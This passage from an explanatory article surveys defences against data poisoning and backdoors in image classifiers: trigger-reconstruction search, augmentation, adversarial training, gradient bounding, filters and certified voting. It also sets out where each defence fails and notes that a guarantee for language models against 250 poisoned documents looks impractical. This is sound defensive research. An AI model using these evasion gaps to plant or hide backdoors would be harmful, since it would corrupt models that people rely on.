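The victim can use the reconstructed patch to repair the model. Wang and colleagues added it to a fifth of a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on the set for one epoch. The backdoors then worked on less than 7 per cent of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean images alone removed one of Liu and colleagues' backdoors and cut the success rate of the other to 11 per cent, but the BadNets backdoors still worked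 on more than 93 per cent of triggered images.

The search has several limits:

- It misses large triggers. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger wider than 14 pixels no longer stood out.
- It misses backdoors if there are many of them. With more than eight of 43 classes affected, the affected classes were too common to be outliers.
- A trigger that works on only one source class requires a separate search for each pair of classes, which is 1,806 searches for 43 classes.
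- It can be slow. The model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early. A full search of the largest models could take 17 days.

The search was built to find small patches, not the triggers of attacks that use control over outsourced training for stealth, such as WaNet's warp and LIRA's image-specific patterns. Nor can it find the backdoor that Yao and colleagues prepared for a class the model did not have yet.

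A customer who can only send queries to a hosted model has even fewer options. According to Cinà and colleagues, later versions of the search don't need gradients, and the customer can also screen inputs as they arrive. One screening method blends each input with other images. If the model keeps classifying the blends as "speed limit" whatever they contain, a trigger in the input is probably causing that result.

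### Changing how the model trains

A victim who runs the training can also try to make the poisons ineffective without finding them. The method that takes the fewest resources is strong augmentation, which alters the training images more heavily than the usual cropping and mirroring. CutMix, for example, pastes a piece of one image into another, which trains the network not to classify an image by a small patch alone.

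Geiping and colleagues tested this on the small-patch backdoor that the filters had missed. Pasting pieces of other images into the training images lowered the attack's success rate from 70 to 26 per cent when the trigger was a noisy checkerboard, and from 80 to 26 per cent when it was the Firefox logo. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and training took no longer. Patches of random noise worked about as well against the checkerboard but lowered the logo's success rate only to 66 per cent, so the pasted patches have to resemble the trigger to some extent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who succeeds a quarter of the time and can try again is still dangerous.

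Their own defence goes further and trains the network against poisons that the defender makes. For every batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It puts about three quarters of the images in a poison group and uses the rest as stand-in targets.
2. It gives the targets a wrong label, the one most common in the poison group.
3. It takes five steps of an attack such as gradient matching, altering the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
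4. It trains the network on both groups with their correct labels.

Over time the network becomes less sensitive to this kind of alteration. The defender does not need to know the real target. The defender also has one advantage over the attacker, who has to work with a surrogate: the defender can fit the practice poisons to the actual network at its current stage of training.

Bounding the gradients is a more general method, borrowed from research on privacy. The program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to the result, to limit each example's influence. Gradient matching relies on the gradient's direction, which shortening does not change. Geiping and colleagues cite a finding by Hong and colleagues that most of the protection comes from the noise. The noise also makes it harder to learn from clean examples.

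The table shows how well these methods and the filters performed against Bullseye Polytope on a frozen extractor. Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Neighbour filter | 75% | 91.9% | 209 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |
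| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Bounded gradients, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 min |
| Adversarial training against altered test images | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
| Adversarial training against poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

Filters have an advantage when the feature extractor is frozen, because the poisons cluster around the target and the training method controls only the head. When the victim trained from scratch, adversarial training against poisons did much better than the filters. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90 per cent to zero and that of MetaPoison from 70 to 10 per cent. With a frozen extractor, it cut the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack from 56 to 25 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent.

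### What the tests leave out

Much of the evidence concerns patch triggers, the easiest attack to reproduce. In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues matched more than 70 defences with the attacks used to test them. Around fifty were tested on patch triggers, eleven on semantic triggers (such as a smile or a pair of glasses), one on Sleeper Agent's kind of attack, and none on optimised indiscriminate attacks with correct labels.

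They also count only one defence against optimised targeted attacks, but that count seems to cover only attacks with wrong labels. Their table lists five defences against clean-label ones, such as MetaPoison and gradient matching. Either way, a defence's excellent record may come only from tests against BadNets.

The tests also tend to assume an attacker who does not know about the defence. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they saw no obvious way around activation clustering, though they called for more work on the question. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues listed two attacks that had defeated it, one of which also defeated spectral signatures, and three separate attacks that had defeated Neural Cleanse. They add that such attacks keep breaking the same few defences. In many cases nobody had tried to break the others, so they are not necessarily stronger.

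The evidence for adversarial training against poisons is somewhat better, because Geiping and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew the defence where they could. These attackers trained a surrogate model with the same defence and settings, which the team found to be the most effective response. However, the team was testing its own defence, and an outsider with more time might find a better attack.

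LightShed's near-perfect detection of Nightshade needs the same caution, as the developers of the protection tool can change it in response.

### Voting, with a guarantee

One family of defences offers a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part each example joins, so an added poison enters only one part and can change at most one vote.

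Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for something else. Each changed vote can cut the lead of 60 by two, so an attacker needs about 30 poisons in 30 different parts to change the result. With 29 poisons the result cannot change, however the attacker made them. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part.

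The guarantee covers backdoors as well, provided that the models would have classified the triggered image correctly without the poisons.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed images. The guarantee covered nine images on CIFAR-10 and 20 on German traffic signs. If an attacker can change only labels, each model can also learn from all the images without their labels, which raises the guarantee to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10. Larger attacks may still fail, but the method can't guarantee that they will.

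Attacks in this field usually alter far more than nine images. The common benchmark lets an attacker alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. To guarantee a prediction against that many changes, the victim would need a lead of 2,000 votes and therefore at least 2,000 models, each trained on 25 images, which is too few for a model to learn to tell ten classes apart well.

The defence lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Even on MNIST, the version for changed labels kept accuracy only somewhat above 93 per cent, while the ordinary digit network in *BadNets* reached 99.5 per cent. To estimate the largest number of models that a victim can use without losing accuracy, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples that the task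 requires.

Computation is less of an obstacle than it seems, because models trained on less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower models on small ImageNet pictures in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. However, the 16 models took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, while the full-sized model took 14.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee from voting by using each training example in several models, assigned according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how many poisons any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit when the models learn as much as possible from each example, so there may not be much more to gain.

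Such guarantees look impractical for large language models, because guarding against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models that all agree, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text.
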